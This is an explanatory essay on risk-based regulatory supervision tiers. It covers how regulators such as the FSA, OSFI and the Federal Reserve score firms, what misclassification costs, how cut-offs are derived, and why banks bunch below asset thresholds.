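# Risk-based tiers in regulatory supervision and what happens when firms are placed in the wrong one

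## What supervision tiers are and why regulators use them

Under risk-based supervision, a regulator sorts firms into tiers according to the harm they might do and gives each tier a different amount of attention. Bank supervisors work this way, as do many regulators of food, pollution, health care and workplace safety, because they have far more firms than staff. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 firms and 60 supervisors, each of whom works about 220 days a year. An even split gives every firm about 13 days, which is enough to read the accounts and hold a few meetings but hardly enough to understand how a complicated business makes its money. If the regulator instead assigns a full-time supervisor to each of 40 firms, it will come to know those 40 well, but the other 960 will share the remaining 20 supervisors and get less than five days each.

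Real ratios can be much worse. British local councils employ trading standards officers to check things like shop scales and pub measures. *Reducing administrative burdens* (Hampton, 2005) reports that in London, each officer had 381 premises to cover in the borough of Sutton and 3,487 in Lambeth.

### The basic terms

*The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, by Wills, argues for extending supervision to the companies that build the most advanced AI models. It defines supervision by two elements: the power to obtain non-public information, and discretion over how to act on it. Supervisors can therefore do more than check that firms obey rules. A bank supervisor can read the minutes of a bank's risk committee, conclude that the bank is growing too fast, and press it to slow down even if it has broken no rule. Many of the bodies that use tiers are inspectorates with narrower powers.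 They visit firms, compare what they find with the rulebook, and then advise, warn or prosecute. Both kinds of body have to decide where to send their people, but a supervisor can offer more to firms in the top tier, so a firm in the bottom tier misses more under a supervisor than under an inspectorate.

A tier is a group of firms that receive the same planned level of supervision, such as all the small lenders that get one visit every three years. Supervisory intensity is the amount of staff time, contact and testing that a firm receives. It is high for a large bank with a permanent team of supervisors and very low for an insurance broker that files one return a year.

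Impact is how much harm a firm's failure would do, and probability is how likely that failure is. Blanc and Faure (2018), in *Smart Enforcement*, use the usual definition of risk, which combines the two. A firm with a 1 per cent chance of a failure that would do £1 billion of harm has an expected loss of £10 million. A firm with a 10 per cent chance of a failure that would do £20 million of harm has an expected loss of only £2 million.

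Canada's bank and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), rates an institution's impact and its risk of failure separately. Under OSFI's *Supervisory Framework*, every institution has a Tier Rating from 1 (highest impact) to 5, based on its size, its complexity and the damage its failure could do to the financial system. It also has an Overall Risk Rating, from 1 (minimal) to 8 (failure imminent), for the risk to its own survival. OSFI uses both ratings to decide how closely to supervise the institution. Its "Tier" is therefore narrower than a tier in the general sense, since two mid-sized insurers with the same Tier Rating can get very different treatment if one is sound and the other is on early warning. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) long used a similar method, combining a score for probability of failure with a rating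 for impact.

Inherent risk is the risk a firm would pose without its own controls, and net risk (OSFI calls it residual risk) is what remains with those controls in place. A neglected septic tank can do only limited harm, so its inherent risk is low. A power station can do a great deal of harm, so its net risk is low only if its safety systems work. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012) treats this distinction as one of the most important for a regulator, because a low net risk depends on managers who may leave or grow careless.

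A regulator can put a firm in a tier that is too low for its true risk (under-classification) or too high (over-classification). The standard examples of under-classification are Northern Rock in Britain and Silicon Valley Bank in the United States, which both failed after supervision that was too light for their risk. A small example of over-classification, from Hampton's review, is a pet cemetery that the Environment Agency inspected eight times a year because the law treated it as a waste site.

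### Tiered duties and tiered attention

Regulators use the word "tier" for two arrangements that people often confuse. In tiered duties, firms' legal obligations vary with their tier. Tiered attention affects only how closely officials watch each firm, and firms in different tiers may owe exactly the same duties.

Canada uses separate tiers for requirements and supervision. OSFI divides small and medium-sized banks into three categories that determine how much capital and liquidity they must hold, and it assigns Tier Ratings separately. It notes that the two often correlate, but not always. Australia has used a single classification for both purposes. The Adviser's *APRA to move to new regulatory framework for banks* describes a regime in which larger institutions faced stricter requirements and more intense supervision. APRA was then preparing to replace its two size classes with three.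 Environmental law has an older form of tiered duties. Some activities need no permission, some need only registration, some fall under general rules, and some need a site-specific permit. The regulator can then sort the permit holders again by how often to visit them.

The distinction matters most when a bank is in the wrong tier. A bank in too light a capital category can hold too little capital without breaking any rule. Unless the supervisor has the power to add requirements for a single bank, it must show that the bank meets the legal criteria for a stricter category or, if the criteria themselves are badly drawn, wait for new ones. A bank in too low an attention tier must still meet the same capital requirements. The danger is that nobody checks whether it does, and the supervisor can begin to correct that by inspecting the bank.

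In practice, tiers that set how much attention a firm receives can also affect its legal duties. Hampton wanted safer businesses to fill in shorter forms, and filing a form is a legal duty. These tiers can also affect what firms pay. The environmental regulators that Black and Baldwin studied charged higher-risk firms higher fees, and the Environment Agency's scoring scheme for industrial sites gave good operators lower charges as well as fewer visits. A firm may therefore have a financial reason to contest its tier even when the tier does not change its main obligations.

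### How the practice spread

The idea of risk-based regulation predates the term. In 1972 the Robens Committee, which reviewed workplace safety for the British government, found that many inspections were brief and unproductive. It proposed that inspectors concentrate on serious problems while firms took more responsibility for themselves. In *Regulatory inspection and the changing legitimacy of health and safety*, Almond and Esbester (2018) treat this as an early version of risk-based strategy, and the Health and Safety Executive, which Parliament created in 1974, as one of its first adopters.

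Financial regulators made the practice more formal. Parliament set up the Financial Services Authority under an Act of 2000 to oversee banks, insurers, investment firms and eventually mortgage brokers. The Authority had to apply one method to firms of very different sizes. It used a risk model called ARROW to score firms on impact and probability, and based the amount of supervision on the result.

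The Hampton review then made a technique used by some regulators the policy for nearly all of them. The Chancellor asked Philip Hampton, a businessman, to find ways to cut the administrative cost of regulation without weakening its results. His final report, in March 2005, covered 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities, which together carried out more than 3 million inspections a year. He found that 36 of the 63 used some form of risk assessment, but only 25 of those let good performers earn fewer visits or lighter reporting. His central rule was that regulators should not spend scarce resources inspecting businesses with low net risk or demanding data from them, whether the risk is low because the work is inherently safe or because the business controls it well.

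Brightmine's *Hampton and the regulators* records that the government accepted all 35 of Hampton's recommendations, and auditors then checked what regulators had done with them. The National Audit Office's *Effective inspection and enforcement* (2008) found that the Food Standards Agency was still improving its system for assessing risk. The National Audit Office carried out the same kind of review of the Financial Services Authority in March 2008. By 2012, Black and Baldwin described risk-based regulation as widespread across the world in environment, finance, food and legal services. Also in 2012, Ofsted, the schools inspectorate in England, exempted schools it had rated outstanding from routine inspection. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England, made the approach central to its latest strategy, but The King's Fund (2025), a health think tank,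 lists gaps in the data CQC used to monitor risk and delays in its response when risks appeared. Shortages of money and skill also limit the spread of risk-based regulation. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *AI for risk based supervision* (2025), most developed countries have a robust version in finance, while middle- and low-income countries still struggle to make it work.

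### The case for tiers

Blanc and Faure argue that detecting and prosecuting every violation would cost far too much, and might be impossible even with near-unlimited resources. Since regulators can't watch every firm closely, they have to choose which ones to focus on, and they may as well choose by risk.

Hampton's evidence shows that regulators who choose inspections by habit instead of risk misdirect their effort. In 2002–03 trading standards officers made 35,000 inspections of premises they had classed as high-risk, reaching only 60 per cent of them, and more than 71,000 inspections of low-risk premises. They tested 22 per cent of alcohol measures and found 2 per cent of those inaccurate, but tested only 10 per cent of traders' weights and found 6 per cent of those inaccurate. Hampton calculated that testing 5 per cent of the measures and 20 per cent of the weights would have matched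 effort to error better and saved a quarter of a million inspections. Errors in alcohol measures were also likely to do customers less harm, because most measures are designed to fail in the customer's favour. The calculation assumes that untested items were inaccurate about as often as tested ones. Only checks on randomly chosen items could establish that, and Hampton held that every risk-based system should keep a small element of random inspection.

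The second reason for using tiers is to reduce the burden on safe firms. Inspections and forms take up the firm's time as well as the regulator's. Hampton cited a survey in which firms with two employees spent over six hours per employee each month on government regulation and paperwork, compared with two hours in firms with more than 50. Small firms fill the lower tiers of most systems that rank by impact, so they stand to gain most from lighter treatment. After the Environment Agency began to score waste sites by risk, its inspections of them fell by a third, from 125,000 a year to 84,000. That was a saving for both the agency and the sites, but the number of inspections doesn't show whether the sites stayed as clean.

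The shortage of inspectors is partly a political choice, however. A review from CQC (2024) notes that between 2013/14 and 2016/17 the commission inspected and rated every acute hospital, ambulance service, general practice and adult social care service it regulated, among others, and concludes that with enough trained inspectors it could and must do so again. This weakens the claim that universal inspection is impossible, but it weakens the case for tiers less, because one visit in three years is far from continuing supervision and even a well-staffed regulator has to decide which hospital to revisit first. The Gaming Board for Great Britain had enough staff to inspect casinos an average of 21 times a year in 1998–99, against its target of 12. It had hardly used a separate programme of detailed reviews for riskier premises, because inspectors had seriously criticised so few casinos. The Board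 responded by inspecting London casinos more often.

### What tiering takes away

Any staff time a regulator adds to the top tier comes almost entirely from the other tiers, and Black and Baldwin complain that policy documents, including Hampton's, tend to underplay this. In the example of the 1,000 firms, the 40 at the top each gained a full-time supervisor because the other 960 lost nearly two-thirds of the attention they would have had under an even split. That trade-off is worthwhile if firms are in the right tiers and stay in the right ones, but low risks change. A site that used to move its waste on quickly may start to store it, or a well-run firm may become complacent, possibly because inspectors have stopped coming. Small risks also add up, as when thousands of farms each release a little effluent into the same river.

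The resources regulators save by inspecting low-risk firms less may not go to supervising high-risk ones. Hampton proposed that regulators spend much of the time saved on advice to businesses, and governments can also keep the savings. Almond and Esbester report that the Health and Safety Executive, which Hampton had praised for its targeting, halved its inspection rate between 2004 and 2007, and that the coalition government elected in 2010 cut scheduled inspections by a further third. There were 481,000 inspections in 1975, 246,000 in 1985, and 23,470 premises inspected in 2013–14 (a slightly different unit). Almond and Esbester argue that "risk-based" took on a more economic meaning than it had in 1972, and made a largely political decision to inspect less look neutral and technical. They also caution that a fall in numbers does not by itself prove a fundamental change of policy.

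Defenders of tiering can reply that the visits low-risk firms lose may not have achieved much. Black and Baldwin cite research suggesting that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that longer gaps between them make little or no difference to how fast compliance decays. If that holds generally, inspecting low-risk firms less often would barely reduce compliance, but it would also be hard to see what high-risk firms gain from extra inspections. Moving staff to high-risk firms makes sense only if an hour of attention prevents more harm there than at low-risk firms. A high risk score does not establish this, because a firm may be dangerous in ways that inspections would not change.

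The labels can also mislead. Black and Baldwin observe that, in practice, "low risk" means low priority for the regulator, which may not match the danger to the public. A firm that one regulator calls low risk may be called high risk by another whose other firms are safer. Organisational pressures also affect the labels. A regulator may declare only as many high risks as it has staff to handle. Its divisions may exaggerate their own risks to win resources, officials reluctant to intervene may understate a risk, and an agency funded by fees has a reason to place more firms in the categories that pay higher fees. Outsiders judge by other standards. For example, residents expect someone to deal with noise and smells, even though these do modest environmental harm. When something goes seriously wrong at a site the regulator had called low-risk, the regulator has to explain why the site was a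 low priority, and perhaps why it will remain one.

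## Scoring firms and sorting them into tiers

To sort firms into tiers, a regulator first decides which harm it wants to prevent and picks facts about firms that should indicate that harm. It turns those facts into scores for impact and probability, then combines the scores. Examiners who know the firm may change the result before the regulator assigns the firm a tier and a share of staff time. A mistake at any step can put a firm in the wrong tier, and later steps won't necessarily correct it.

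### Choosing the harm and the indicators

*The Development of Risk Based Regulation in Financial Services* (Black, 2004) draws on interviews with the officials who designed ARROW, the scoring model of Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA). Parliament had given the FSA four objectives: market confidence, public understanding of finance, consumer protection and less financial crime. The designers found these too vague to score a firm against, so they asked how the FSA might fail to meet them and arrived at 15 "risks to objectives" in seven groups, including financial failure, market abuse and money laundering. Losses to a firm's own shareholders did not in themselves count as a risk, because no objective covered them.

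The FSA measured impact by firm size, using total assets and deposits for banks, assets and liabilities for life insurers, and annual turnover for firms that sold financial products. Size is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it can miss much of the harm a firm's failure would cause. When the Australian insurer HIH collapsed, more than half of the country's builders held their insurance with it and had to stop work, a risk that a supervisor could not have seen from HIH's total assets.

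Probability is harder to score, because the most readily available figures describe a firm's present condition and the regulator wants to know about its future. Canadian officials faced this problem in the 1990s when they considered copying an American law that ties supervisors' actions to a bank's capital level. According to Black, they decided that capital figures reveal trouble too late, and added softer indicators, such as whether a bank follows its own risk policies. Three Federal Reserve employees, Bondarenko, Henderson and Nankivel (2020), give an American example in *Improved Risk Identification Helps Tailor Examinations to Banks' Risk Levels*. The median bank returned about 1.1 per cent on its assets in both 2007 and 2018. But on more forward-looking measures, such as interest costs compared with those of similar banks, more small banks had high earnings risk in 2007 than in 2018.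 The Federal Reserve calculated the 2007 results years later, using measures it did not have at the time, so they are weaker evidence than a forecast made in 2007 would have been.

### How ARROW scored a firm

The FSA scored impact first, in four bands from low to high. For small firms, it considered how much of the damage from a failure the ombudsman and the compensation scheme would absorb. A few firms were so large that nobody doubted they belonged at the top. For the many firms in between, officials set thresholds and checked whether each firm fell roughly where they expected. The thresholds therefore partly reproduced what officials already believed, although they looked objective. More than 80 per cent of firms ended up in the low band and 1 per cent in the high band.

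The FSA did not individually assess probability for low-impact firms. It sampled their returns and might, in exceptional cases, visit one as part of a project on a wider theme, but it made no random visits. For about four firms in five, the tier therefore depended almost entirely on size. The FSA's guidance for small firms, which survives in the PRA Rulebook, described a typical low-impact firm as one with a simple business, local retail clients and no recent history of regulatory problems. The lack of recent problems is evidence about probability rather than impact, and it is weak evidence if the regulator has rarely examined the firm.

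For every other firm, supervisors scored up to 45 elements of risk. These covered the firm's business, such as its strategy, lending and type of customer, and its controls, such as its internal systems, board and attitude to compliance. Supervisors scored each element against the risks to the FSA's objectives. Software then combined the elements into groups and gave each group the highest score of any element in it, so a group with four low scores and one high score was rated high.

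Scoring a group of elements by its highest score exposes a serious weakness that an average would hide, and that weakness may cause the firm to fail. But it also lets errors push the group's score upwards. If supervisors wrongly score a sound element as high 5 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, a completely sound firm has a 23 per cent chance of a high score for a group of five elements.

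The FSA later revised the model. The National Audit Office's *A Review under Section 12 of the Financial Services and Markets Act* (2007) described a version in which supervisors began with the risks in a firm's environment and business, then allowed for its controls, its governance and other protections such as spare capital. This produced a net probability, again in four bands. *FSA explains Arrow risk framework*, in the trade paper Professional Adviser, gives the formula as impact multiplied by probability.

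That formula works for real quantities, such as harm in pounds and percentage chances, but it can go wrong with bands. Suppose a regulator numbers its bands from 1 to 4 and multiplies each firm's two ratings. A giant bank that is unlikely to fail scores 4 (4 × 1), and so does a small broker that is very likely to fail (1 × 4). But if the bank's failure would do 1,000 times as much harm, the two expected losses are equal only if the bank is 1,000 times less likely to fail. A regulator can avoid this problem by keeping the two ratings separate, as Canada's does, and deciding what to do with each combination.

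The last step was to assign staff to firms. In 2007 the FSA had a team of eight for HSBC and a dedicated supervisor for each of the 1,000 largest firms. It dealt with smaller firms mostly by letter and through a call centre. At the National Audit Office's request, the FSA compared the hours spent on each firm over three years with the firm's risk score. The NAO found a fairly strong correlation and concluded that the FSA appeared to be allocating its resources effectively. The correlation is good evidence that the FSA allocated staff time according to the scores, but it can't show that the scores were right, since a firm with too low a score would also have received too few hours. The time records also didn't distinguish a director's hours from a graduate recruit's.

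Nearly 80 per cent of the FSA's own supervisors who answered the auditors' survey thought the FSA usually identified the key risks, but only 46 per cent thought it usually put its resources in the right places to deal with them. Another 46 per cent said it sometimes did.

### The Federal Reserve's portfolios

The Federal Reserve supervises many American banks and the companies that own them. It first sorts them into portfolios, mainly by total assets. The figures below are for the end of 2025 and come from its *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2026). They leave out five savings and loan companies whose main business is insurance or commerce.

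| Portfolio | Who is in it | Institutions | Total assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community | US firms under $10 billion | 3,316 | $3.1 trillion |
| Regional and smaller foreign | US firms from $10 billion to $100 billion, and foreign banks with less than $100 billion in the US | 238 | $4.4 trillion |
| Large and foreign | Other US firms of $100 billion or more, and foreign banks with at least that much in the US | 33 | $9.7 trillion |
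| Global systemically important | The eight largest and most complex US banks | 8 | $16.7 trillion |

Community banks make up 92 per cent of the institutions in the table and hold 9 per cent of the assets, while the eight institutions at the top hold almost half. If assets are a fair measure of impact, supervisors have a strong case for giving larger institutions more attention.

Supervision changes sharply when a bank reaches $100 billion in assets, so a bank with $99 billion may be almost identical to one with $101 billion but be supervised very differently. In its review of the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve explains that a regional bank has one central contact on the supervisory staff, who combines monitoring with occasional examinations. A large bank has a dedicated team and much more continuous monitoring. It also takes part in examinations that cover the same subject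 at several banks at once, so that supervisors can compare them.

A firm can also move to a different portfolio because the regulator changes how it groups firms, even if the firm itself stays the same. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*, foreign banks used to belong to the large-bank programme regardless of size. By June 2026, the Federal Reserve had moved those with less than $100 billion in US assets into the same portfolio as regional banks.

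The euro area also sorts banks mainly by size. Under the 2013 EU regulation that made it a supervisor, the European Central Bank directly supervises banks with more than €30 billion in assets and leaves most smaller ones to national authorities. It normally also supervises the three most significant banks in each participating country, even if they are below the threshold, because a bank too small to matter to the euro area as a whole can still be very important to Malta or Estonia.

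### Using data to set examination hours

A bank's size is a poor guide to how likely it is to get into trouble. For state-chartered banks that belong to the Federal Reserve System and fall below the $100 billion line, the Federal Reserve estimates that likelihood with a programme called Bank Exams Tailored to Risk (BETR), introduced in 2019. Unlike ARROW, which skipped the probability score for small firms, BETR covers even the smallest of these banks. This is practical because its models use financial reports that banks already file.

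BETR uses separate models for ten kinds of risk, including credit, liquidity, management and money laundering controls, and puts a bank in a low, moderate or high tier for each instead of giving it a single score. A bank may therefore get a thorough review of its loans and a brief one of its liquidity. The Federal Reserve's *Bank Exams Tailored to Risk (BETR)* (2019) defines the tiers by what would happen in a bad market over the next 12 to 24 months. High-risk activities would often lead to a bad outcome, such as severe losses or a rating downgrade, and moderate-risk activities occasionally would. Low-risk activities are unlikely to lead to one under any market conditions.

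To build a model, analysts take data from past banking cycles and look for the indicators that best predicted trouble a year or two later. For credit risk, Bondarenko and colleagues list indicators such as rapid loan growth, overdue payments and heavy lending to farms or commercial property. One possible bad outcome is a "Texas ratio" in the worst tenth of all commercial banks. The ratio is

(bad loans + foreclosed property) ÷ (tangible equity capital + reserves for loan losses).

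A bank with $40 million in the numerator and $50 million in the denominator has a ratio of 80 per cent. There is always a worst tenth of banks, so this outcome measures how a bank compares with others and doesn't show that it is close to failing.

Before the examination starts, automatic rules can raise the tier that the models assigned, for example when a bank crosses a set threshold. The Federal Reserve can add such rules when markets change. Examiners can also raise or lower the tier if they know something that isn't in the data, but they must record their reasons. They might raise it because a key manager is leaving, or lower it because government guarantees cover a bank's farm loans.

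Each tier comes with a suggested range of hours and a set of procedures. Examiners carry out the full set and test individual transactions in high-risk areas, but do much less in low-risk areas, mainly to confirm that the risk is low. If the total time differs from the suggestion by 10 per cent or more, they have to explain why.

The Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, studied how three regional Reserve Banks used the programme in 2022 and 2023. Its report, *The Bank Exams Tailored to Risk Process Promotes Risk-Focused Supervision* (2025), found that examiners raised the suggested credit tier in 24 per cent of examinations and lowered it in 4 per cent. They raised the liquidity tier in 14 per cent, often because interest rates were rising. In at least half of the examinations, the hours spent on credit and liquidity differed materially from the suggested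 hours. San Francisco often needed more time because it had unusual and complex banks, while Kansas City often needed less because its examiners were experienced.

This pattern may arise because the models miss real risks that examiners know about, or because examiners find it safer to raise a tier than to lower one. The OIG found some support for both explanations. In 18 examinations it reviewed closely, it found five banks with unusual business models, and examiners had raised at least some tiers at all five because the scoring models did not capture those businesses. But two of the 16 examiners it interviewed had felt pressure to keep the suggested tier, and said this was more likely when they wanted to lower it. One reported that their Reserve Bank had an informal policy against lowering tiers at all.

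The OIG warns that these results may not hold at other Reserve Banks, but they suggest a problem for any scoring system. The models work least well for unusual firms, so the regulator must rely on an examiner who knows the firm well, and a firm in the bottom tier is less likely to have one. The Federal Reserve OIG had earlier named an unusual business model among the causes of Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

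### Four types of low risk

Two firms can have the same low score for different reasons. Black and Baldwin divide low risks by whether they are low without any controls (inherent) or only because of controls (net), and by whether they are stable or liable to change. They group risks that may accumulate across many sites with those liable to change.

| Type | Why the risk is low | Example | What to watch |
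|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent, stable | It can't do serious harm, and the activity is unlikely to change | A single septic tank | Very little |
| Inherent, may change or accumulate | It can't do serious harm as it now operates, but the activity may change or many others may do the same | A workshop that may switch to a more toxic solvent | Changes in materials or volumes, and the number of similar sites |
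| Net, stable | It could do serious harm, but reliable management prevents this | A fuel depot with automatic shut-offs and a settled team | Whether the controls still work |
| Net, may change or accumulate | It could do serious harm, and the management that prevents this may not last | A chemical store that relies on one experienced manager | The manager, the controls, and the number of similar sites |

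If an accident at the chemical store would do £10 million of harm and, without controls, has a 20 per cent chance of happening each year, the store's inherent risk is an expected £2 million a year. Good controls that cut the chance to 1 per cent would reduce its net risk to £100,000 a year. A workshop with no special controls and a 20 per cent annual chance of an accident that would do £500,000 of harm has the same net risk. But if the store's manager leaves and the controls lapse, its net risk rises 20-fold, whereas a change of manager at the workshop makes hardly any difference.

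The regulator therefore needs to monitor the two differently. It can follow the workshop through simple facts, such as what it uses and how much, most of which can be collected on a form. The store may still be using the same chemicals in the same amounts, without accidents, long after its controls begin to weaken, so someone has to test the controls themselves by checking who is now in charge, whether the alarms work and whether staff fix the faults they find.

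In practice, regulators may do the opposite. Black and Baldwin surveyed staff at the environmental regulators in the UK and Ireland and found that the regulators treated good management as a strong sign that a site would cause few problems, and saw less need to inspect such sites. Fewer inspections are a reasonable reward for good performance, but they also mean fewer visits to the sites whose scores depend most on what inspectors would find there. Many respondents said that changes in risk were very hard to spot and that they often learned of them from complaints. Neighbours can usefully report smells and noise, but they are unlikely to know that an alarm has stopped working.

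Whether a risk is stable also depends on how often the regulator reviews it, because Black and Baldwin judge stability over the period between reviews. If an agency moves from yearly reviews to one every five years, it can no longer treat many risks as stable, even though nothing has changed at the sites.

### What distorts the scores

Because scores determine where staff and money go, the people who produce them have reasons to adjust them. When divisions exaggerate their risks to win staff, the more assertive ones gain at the expense of the others, and the comparison between sectors becomes unreliable. One official told Black that the FSA's problem was "how to compare apples, pears and Ford Cortinas". A common scoring method helps, and the FSA added panels to challenge the ratings. But a panel can question a score more easily than it can notice a firm that nobody has mentioned.

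If an agency charges higher fees in higher tiers, it gains by moving firms up. It can remove this incentive by separating fees from tiers, but it then loses a way to make riskier firms pay for the extra work they cause.

A regulator can also limit its high-risk ratings to the number of firms it has the staff to supervise closely, even though it should base staffing on the ratings. Suppose 60 firms need close supervision and the regulator can manage 40. If it rates only 40 as high-risk, its records will show that every high-risk firm has a full team. Supervision hours will appear to match the risk scores very well, and the regulator will have no figures to support a request for more staff.

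The FSA's treatment of credit unions shows how planned spending can raise a score. The FSA knew it would have to spend heavily to introduce credit unions to regulation, and felt a social responsibility to keep the new rules from driving them out of business. ARROW would not have justified the cost, so the FSA gave credit unions a higher impact rating, in effect counting £1 in a credit union as worth more than £1 in a bank. The aim may have been good, but the ratings would have misled anyone who later used them to compare the two sectors. Recording the extra spending as an exception would have been clearer.

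Scores can also mislead because of what the regulator chooses to score, even when nobody has tried to influence them. Suppose that a river can absorb 1,000 units of pollution a year, a factory releases 300, and 2,000 farms release one unit each. A regulator that scores each site will put the factory at the top and every farm at the bottom, although the farms together release twice what the river can absorb. If it scores farming as a single activity, farming comes first. Visiting all 2,000 farms would still make little sense, so a general rule on fertiliser or a campaign aimed at one common practice may work better. Black and Baldwin found that most environmental agencies organised their work around legal categories such as water and waste, so different teams might each visit the same farm several times a year.

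### An illustrative example: 1,000 firms

Even an undistorted score misclassifies some firms, and the number depends heavily on how rare high-risk firms are. In a hypothetical example, a regulator sorts 1,000 firms, of which 50 are truly high-risk, into two tiers. Its score catches 80 per cent of the high-risk firms and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others.

| | Truly high-risk | Not high-risk | Total |
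|---|---|---|---|
| High tier | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Low tier | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 firms are high-risk, and a score places 40 of them (80 per cent) in the high tier and misses ten. It also places 95 of the 950 other firms (10 per cent) in that tier. The high tier therefore has 135 firms, and only 40 of them, or about 30 per cent, belong there. Wrong entries outnumber right ones by more than two to one, even with a modest rate of false alarms, because there are 19 other firms for every high-risk one. If 200 of the 1,000 firms were high-risk, a score with the same error rates would put 240 in the high tier, and two-thirds of them would belong there.

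The low tier looks much better, with only ten of its 865 firms misplaced, or about one in 87. A supervisor could handle dozens of low-tier firms without meeting one of the ten, and might reasonably conclude that the tier's firms were correctly placed.

The 60 supervisors from the earlier example have 13,200 working days a year between them. If each firm in the high tier gets 60 days, the tier uses 8,100 days, and the remaining 5,100 give each low-tier firm just under six. A high-risk firm wrongly scored as low-risk therefore receives about a tenth of the attention it would have had in the high tier. The 95 firms wrongly scored as high-risk take up 5,700 days, more than two-fifths of the total.

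A real regulator would not have the first two columns of the table. It would know that it had put 135 firms in one tier and 865 in the other, but not how many firms were in the wrong tier or which ones they were.

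## Where to set the cut-off, and what over-classification costs

A regulator must decide how high a firm has to score to be placed in the top tier, even if it can't tell which firms are in the wrong tier. A lower cut-off catches more of the dangerous firms but also brings in more safe ones. The best cut-off depends on how much harm close supervision prevents and how much it costs.

### Deriving the cut-off

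It is worth supervising a firm closely if the harm this can be expected to prevent is greater than the extra cost:

p × r × L > C

Here p is the firm's chance of failing within a year under light supervision, r is the share of those failures that close supervision would prevent, and L is the loss if the firm fails. C is the extra yearly cost of supervising the firm closely instead of lightly, and it should include the firm's own time and spending as well as the regulator's. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the cut-off for p:

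p* = C ÷ (r × L)

Suppose, for illustration, that close supervision costs an extra £0.4 million a year and prevents 25 per cent of failures. If a firm's failure would do £200 million of harm, the cut-off is an annual chance of failure of 0.4 ÷ (0.25 × 200), or 0.8 per cent. If it would do £20 million of harm, the cut-off is 8 per cent. A firm with a 2 per cent annual chance of failure therefore belongs in the top tier in the first case and in a lower tier in the second.

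| Loss if the firm fails | Cut-off if close supervision prevents 25% of failures | Cut-off if it prevents 10% |
|---|---|---|
| £20 million | 8% | 20% |
| £50 million | 3.2% | 8% |
| £200 million | 0.8% | 2% |
| £1 billion | 0.16% | 0.4% |

The last column matters because regulators know least about r. Scores for probability and impact are rough estimates of p and L, but none of the scoring systems described above includes an estimate of r. Yet a high r can matter more than a high p. In a sector where 10 per cent of firms would otherwise fail each year and supervisors can save only one in 20 of those, they prevent 0.5 failures a year per 100 firms. In a sector where 2 per cent would fail and supervisors can save half, they prevent one.

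There is good evidence that r is above zero for banks. Kandrac and Schlusche (2021), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, studied American savings institutions in several states where supervision fell for reasons unrelated to how risky the institutions were. These institutions made riskier loans, grew faster, relied more on low-quality capital and failed more often than institutions under identical rules elsewhere. An earlier version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017), also reports that the extra risk-taking stopped two years later, after examiners arrived from other parts of the country. That timing makes it harder to attribute the risk-taking to the local economy alone.

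The failures also cost more, partly because supervisors took longer to close insolvent institutions. Close supervision can therefore reduce L as well as p, but the simple formula includes only the effect on p. If a firm has a 1 per cent chance each year of a £200 million loss, its expected loss is £2 million a year. Cutting the chance to 0.75 per cent saves £0.5 million a year. If supervision also cuts the loss to £160 million, the saving rises to £0.8 million.

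L should include the firm's share of the damage when many firms fail together, which can be large even if each firm is small. *Over the Line* (Labonte and Perkins, 2021), a report for the US Congress, cites an estimate that the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and early 1990s cost taxpayers about $124 billion. More than 1,000 institutions failed, most of them small, at an average cost of about $119 million. If a regulator can't hire more staff, C is the harm those staff could have prevented at another firm. If that harm is £0.6 million, the cut-off for the £200 million firm rises from 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

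### When the regulator is unsure of the probability

Suppose the regulator thinks a firm with a potential loss of £200 million has a 0.5 per cent chance of failing each year. That puts it below the 0.8 per cent cut-off. But the regulator also thinks there is one chance in ten that it has misjudged the firm and the true figure is 5 per cent. The average is

(0.9 × 0.5%) + (0.1 × 5%) = 0.95%,

so the firm belongs above the cut-off, even though it is probably safe. The average is the right figure to use because the expected benefit of supervision is proportional to p.

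Under-classifying the firm would cost far more than over-classifying it. If the true figure is 0.5 per cent, close supervision prevents an expected £0.25 million of harm at a cost of £0.4 million, so over-classifying the firm wastes £0.15 million a year. If the true figure is 5 per cent, close supervision would prevent £2.5 million of harm, so under-classifying the firm loses £2.1 million net. Lighter supervision would break even only if the odds that the firm was safe were 14 to one, and here they are nine to one.

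Uncertainty doesn't always justify a higher tier. If the same firm's failure would cost only £20 million, an average of 0.95 per cent would still be far below the 8 per cent cut-off. It may also be cheaper to investigate the firm's risk first. Supervising the larger firm closely without knowing its true risk has an expected net benefit of £75,000 a year. If the regulator knew the risk, it would supervise the firm closely only in the one case in ten that called for it, and the expected net benefit would be £210,000 a year. An investigation that established the firm's risk for a year would therefore be worth up to £135,000.

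The weak point in this reasoning is the one-in-ten chance. A cautious official could invent a small chance of disaster for almost any firm and move the firm to a higher tier. The figure needs some basis, such as how often firms with similar scores later turned out to be dangerous.

### Banks that avoid the next tier

The best evidence on the cost of being in a higher tier comes from American banks, because many of their tiers start at an exact dollar value of assets. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, subjected banks with more than $10 billion in assets to examinations by a new consumer protection agency, annual stress tests and a cap on the fees they charge shops for debit card payments. Holding companies with more than $50 billion faced stricter capital and liquidity requirements and had to write plans for their own orderly failure.

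If these requirements are costly, banks should bunch just below the limits. Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang of the New York Fed tested this in *Fear of $10 Billion* (Liberty Street Economics, 2016). They compared quarterly observations of banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets from roughly five years before the Act and five years after it. The share below $10 billion rose from 48 to 77 per cent. The proportion of observations from $9 billion up to $10 billion that were followed by a full year above the limit fell from 15 per cent (25 of 167) to 7 per cent (16 of 217). There was no similar change between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion, so a general change in bank sizes is an unlikely explanation. They found no systematic evidence of bunching at $50 billion, but only a handful of banks were near that limit.

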